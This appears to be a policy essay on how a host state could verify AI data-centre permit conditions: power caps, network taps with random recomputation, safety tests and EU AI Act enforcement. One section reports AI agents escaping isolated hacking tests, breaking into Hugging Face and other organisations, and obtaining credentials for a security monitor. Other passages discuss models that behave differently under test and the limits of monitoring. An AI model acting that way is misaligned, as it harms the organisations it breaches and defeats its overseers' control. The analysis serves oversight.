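| Only approved models | Continuing access now, perhaps installed taps later | Signed statements from chips about their software | Low | A change after the check, or a forbidden use of an approved model |
| Named customers only | Continuing access to records | Customer register, compared with ownership records | Moderate for names, low for real owners | Front companies and resellers |
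| Weight security | Continuing access to systems and staff | Audits and trial break-ins | Low | A stolen login, or a copy kept elsewhere |
| Safety tests before use | Continuing access to the model and its developer | Tests by the host's own experts | Low | A different version in service, or a model that behaves differently under test |
| Incident reports | Continuing honesty from the developer | Reports, compared with accounts from victims and staff | Low | An incident that nobody noticed |

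### Limits on power, chips and small sites

A power limit is easy to check because the grid company's meter measures the quantity that the permit restricts. The reading doesn't depend on who owns the chips, what they are computing or whether the weights are in an enclave. The host also has to meter any gas turbines on the site.

A host can also use a power limit instead of a FLOP threshold. A 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 systems would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so an eight-megawatt site would need about a year. If Malaysia capped a site in Johor at eight megawatts, it would know without seeing any logs that a six-month run had almost certainly stayed below the threshold. The cap would have to fall as chips became more efficient. It would also exclude most of the campuses that hosts are competing to attract, so it suits a host that wants inference for local users more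 than one that wants frontier training.

Inspectors can count the chips during a visit, but the count is out of date as soon as more are delivered. The power reading still puts an upper limit on how many extra chips could be running.

A host can meet only one safety condition by itself, the ability to shut a site down, because it controls the grid, the fuel trucks and the network carriers. A host may instead want the operator to be able to stop a particular model on request. On a campus that serves one developer, officials could order a drill and watch the meter for a drop in load. In a shared cloud, one customer's share of the load would be hard to identify, and a drill in Johor would not show whether the operator could stop copies of the model in Singapore.

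### From satellites to network taps

Early work on verification dealt with governments that had no access at all. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. Five need little or nothing from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require the country to allow inspections of data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The last two rely on chips that could report their location or activity.

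A host state is in a much better position than the governments in that paper, because the meters, customs posts and building are on its own territory. But the ten methods address only how much computing there is and whether someone is using it for a forbidden training run, not whether a model is safe.

The six layers that Baker and colleagues proposed the following year go further because they are meant to establish which models, data and code a site used. A verifier that knows this can run whatever tests a rule calls for. The proposal covers only large uses, meaning thousands of chips for several months, which spares smaller customers. Three of the layers need equipment and three depend on people.

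| Method | What exists | What is still only a design | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Checks on start-up software, and confidential computing | Activity logs that hold up when the chip's owner is the suspect | Chipmaker, operator and developer |
| Taps on the links between chips | General equipment for copying network traffic | Analysis proving that a cluster ran only the declared work | Operator, developer, and customers whose data crosses the links |
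| Sensors, plus a rerun of the declared work | Laboratory tests, mostly on single chips | Trusted clusters for the reruns, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers | Operator and developer |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Similar programs in other fields | Little that is technical | The host alone, for staff on its territory |

Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but chips that turn out to be insecure might need replacing, and the verifier has to trust the supplier. Taps and sensors could go onto chips already in use, though the strongest kind of tap would require new hardware around the chip. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowers and interviews as unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

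According to their paper, nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. A host could benefit immediately from writing the same rule into a permit. Malaysia would then have to prove only that an operator had turned inspectors away or unplugged a sensor, not that it had trained a forbidden model.

### Committed records and random recomputation

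The most detailed plan for the taps comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, imagines an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. The party that runs the hardware has to prove what it did, and the other party checks. With a host state as the checker, the system would work roughly as follows:

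1. Simple devices on the network cables copy the traffic going in and out of the AI servers.
2. Each device computes a hash of the traffic, signs it and sends only the hash to the host. The operator stores the traffic itself.
3. Later, the host picks some hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them. The operator can't substitute a cleaner version, because its hash would no longer match.
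4. The operator loads that traffic into a sealed set of computers at the site, with no outside connection. These rerun the declared model on the recorded input and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. The host receives an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, for instance that the work came from an approved model. Prompts and weights never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

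Step 2 makes the records "committed", meaning the operator has fixed its account of the work before it knows which part the host will ask about.

Choosing records at random keeps the number of checks small. If a fraction f of the records is false and the host checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance, whether the site produces a million records or a billion. At a 100-megawatt site with H100s, 1% of the capacity is about 600 chips, which would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A few hundred checks would therefore be enough to enforce that threshold, provided the hidden work crossed a cable with a tap on it. For work that doesn't cross a tapped cable, Cankaya adds physical guards and an accounting of how much computation the hardware could have done in the time.

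Rerunning training takes more computation. Suppose a run uses 16,000 chips for 90 days and the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, dividing the run into 2,160 segments. If 5% of the segments were false, the host would have to rerun about 60 to be 95% sure of catching one. A trusted cluster of 500 similar chips, about 3% of the original hardware, would need 80 days to rerun them. Shorter segments would speed this up, but the operator would have to store many more checkpoints.

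The computers also have to reproduce the original result, but AI chips often give slightly different numbers when they repeat a calculation because the order of the additions changes. If one honest record in 10,000 failed to match, a host making 300 checks a day would get about one innocent mismatch a month. Cankaya thinks both sides need a fixed procedure for determining whether a mismatch came from an error or deception. Without one, a cheater could blame every mismatch on a fault, and an honest operator could be accused of cheating because of a hardware error.

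Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya believes that ordinary components would be enough, and wants installation to take weeks or months and the system to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes in the draft and says the part on threats is underdeveloped.

The design only partly suits a host state. It needs guards, cameras and occasional inspections to stop anyone from tampering with the taps, and a host can post guards at a building in Johor far more easily than Washington could post them in China. But the draft treats any chip that the checking party didn't make at home as untrustworthy, even after an inspection, and most hosts make no suitable chips. They would have to buy taps from several countries and compare the results, and an American operator might object to Chinese equipment on its cables.

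The larger problem is that a host acting alone would need others to agree. Under a treaty, each government could order its own companies to accept the taps. Without one, the host would need the operator to split its cables and keep the records, and the developer to load its weights into the sealed computers. If a US export licence came with a security plan for the site, Washington might have a say too. The host would also need the operator's continuing consent, because the operator would have to keep answering challenges for as long as the site ran.

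### Why a megawatt is easier to check than a safety test

Suppose Malaysia's permit for a Johor campus contains two conditions. The site may draw no more than 50 megawatts, and nobody may offer a model to users until it passes a test showing it won't help someone build a biological weapon.

Officials can check the first condition by comparing the site's electricity meter reading with the limit. An operator can't compute without using electricity, which can be physically measured. If the meter reads 62 megawatts and the limit is lower, the site has broken the rule, whatever the operator's explanation.

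The second condition concerns how a model behaves, which officials can't observe from outside. They first have to know which model is running. Brief retraining on a small set of examples can remove a model's refusals without changing its size, so officials can't distinguish the two versions by measuring power use. They then need access to the model, ideally with its outer safeguards off, and experts who know what to ask. If those experts fail to get dangerous help from it, a more skilled person with better tools may still succeed. The developer could also change the model the day after the test.

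Taps and recomputation would solve the first and last of these problems by showing that the model in service is the one the experts tested, but they wouldn't improve the test itself. Baker and colleagues similarly say of their whole framework that a verifier could be certain a model scored below some limit and still not know whether the limit makes anyone safer. According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect would be an approved model doing forbidden work.

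Host officials would also struggle to confirm that model weights are secure. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Inspectors in Johor could check the locks and guards, but a thief would more likely log in from another country with stolen credentials. A trial break-in can prove that a site is insecure, but a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't get in.

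### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an AI agent inside its systems and stopped it. It told the public and reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. Several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had been taking a test of hacking ability with some safeguards off. They escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers.

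Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI says its security team also noticed the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies got in touch.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that the company began on July 23. The review found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the test machines had internet access even though Claude had been told they did not. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had not known about them for about three months. It notified the three organizations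 on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The victim found the first intrusion and the developer found the other three. Neither company said in its announcement that it had told a government beforehand, and governments probably learned most of what they knew from these disclosures. OpenAI went public after Hugging Face did, and Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had gone public.

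If the tests had run at a site in Johor, Malaysia's instruments would have been of little use. The meter would have recorded ordinary inference, and the customer register would have correctly named the developer. Taps would have recorded the traffic, but a random check would probably have missed the break-ins. An inspector would have had to open about 55,000 of the 141,006 runs to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the six that contained them. Rerunning those runs would have confirmed that the records were genuine, which was never in doubt, but finding the break-ins required someone to read the records.

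Records outside the company's control might still be useful. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. An agent with these credentials might be able to tamper with the company's logs, although there is no report that these agents did.

Anthropic's three cases also show how much behavior can vary between models in ways that no sensor would detect. In each case, a different model came across signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 first suspected that it was on the real internet, then rejected the idea. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, but a regulator that had tested only one of these models would have learned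 little about the others.

The break-ins also complicate the testing condition, because they happened during the kind of safety testing that a careful host would demand. The models were running without the usual safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. A host that requires tests on its territory should probably also require a sealed environment for them and check the network connections itself. Its engineers can inspect the physical connections with help from the carriers.

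### What the European Commission has asked

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them. When the incidents happened, the Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. But the office could not force anyone to answer its questions until August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that until then it could engage with companies only informally.

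Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can now demand any information it needs to judge whether a company complies. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for false or incomplete answers.

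The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model when it conducts an evaluation. This access can exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the company broke the law. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

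On paper, the Commission can demand the weights, which Malaysia would have the most trouble getting. Its claim rests on the European market, as in the cases of OVHcloud in Canada and Apple in Britain, and would be just as strong if Europe hosted no data centers. It has not publicly used this power on either company.

So far it has asked questions. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Office had sent requests covering security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the office found the documents both had already volunteered insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations in the EU. According to the Commission, its scientific panel of 60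 independent experts held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

As of December 6, 2026, the EU had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it was preparing them and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson said the EU had only sent requests and was studying the replies.

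The main legal doubt is whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and the models were in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as the first test of that boundary. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. That reply seems strongest for models already on sale and weakest for prototypes that a company never meant to release. The incidents involved both kinds.

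### Would fines work better than sensors?

A skeptic could argue that a host should rely on disclosure laws instead of taps and meters. The developer already has the transcripts, the test results and the staff who understand them. A host can already pass a law requiring the developer to hand over this information, with a large fine for lying, while the best monitoring equipment is still at the draft stage. Such a law also covers facts about behavior that no sensor can detect. Companies answered the Commission's requests within weeks, without an inspector entering a data center.

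This argument is mostly right for the conditions at the bottom of the table. Nobody has proposed an instrument that would have detected Anthropic's incidents, and a legal duty to review test transcripts might have revealed them in April.

But a company can report only what it knows, and may decide that an incident doesn't count. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law doesn't state clearly how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a report on agents that had taken over a disused German wiki to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission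 wouldn't say when it received the report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Someone also has to read the answers. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, and The Next Web reports that the enforcement unit has 36 people. Anthropic's review alone covered 141,006 test runs.

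Fines and independent evidence also depend on each other. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the gain. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If hiding a violation would save it $150 million, the fine deters it only when it expects more than a 10% chance of discovery. Two of Anthropic's three victims didn't know that anyone had broken in, so a less candid company might have put its chance of discovery below 10%.

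Sensors improve a host's chance of detecting violations that leave a physical trace, such as an undeclared training run. For skipped safety tests and unreported incidents, the most likely source of independent evidence is a person who was there. A host with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more at present from protecting and rewarding whistleblowers than from buying taps. Most people who run safety tests live in the developer's home country, though, so the host would have to accept reports from abroad.

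A medium-sized host can't easily copy the European fines. If Malaysia threatened to fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, the developer could stop serving the country. Malaysia could ask for less by requiring any developer that runs its own campus in Johor to send the trade ministry a copy of the incident reports it files with the AI Office, as with the filings that operators make in Washington. Refusing would be awkward for a company that had already given the same document to another government.
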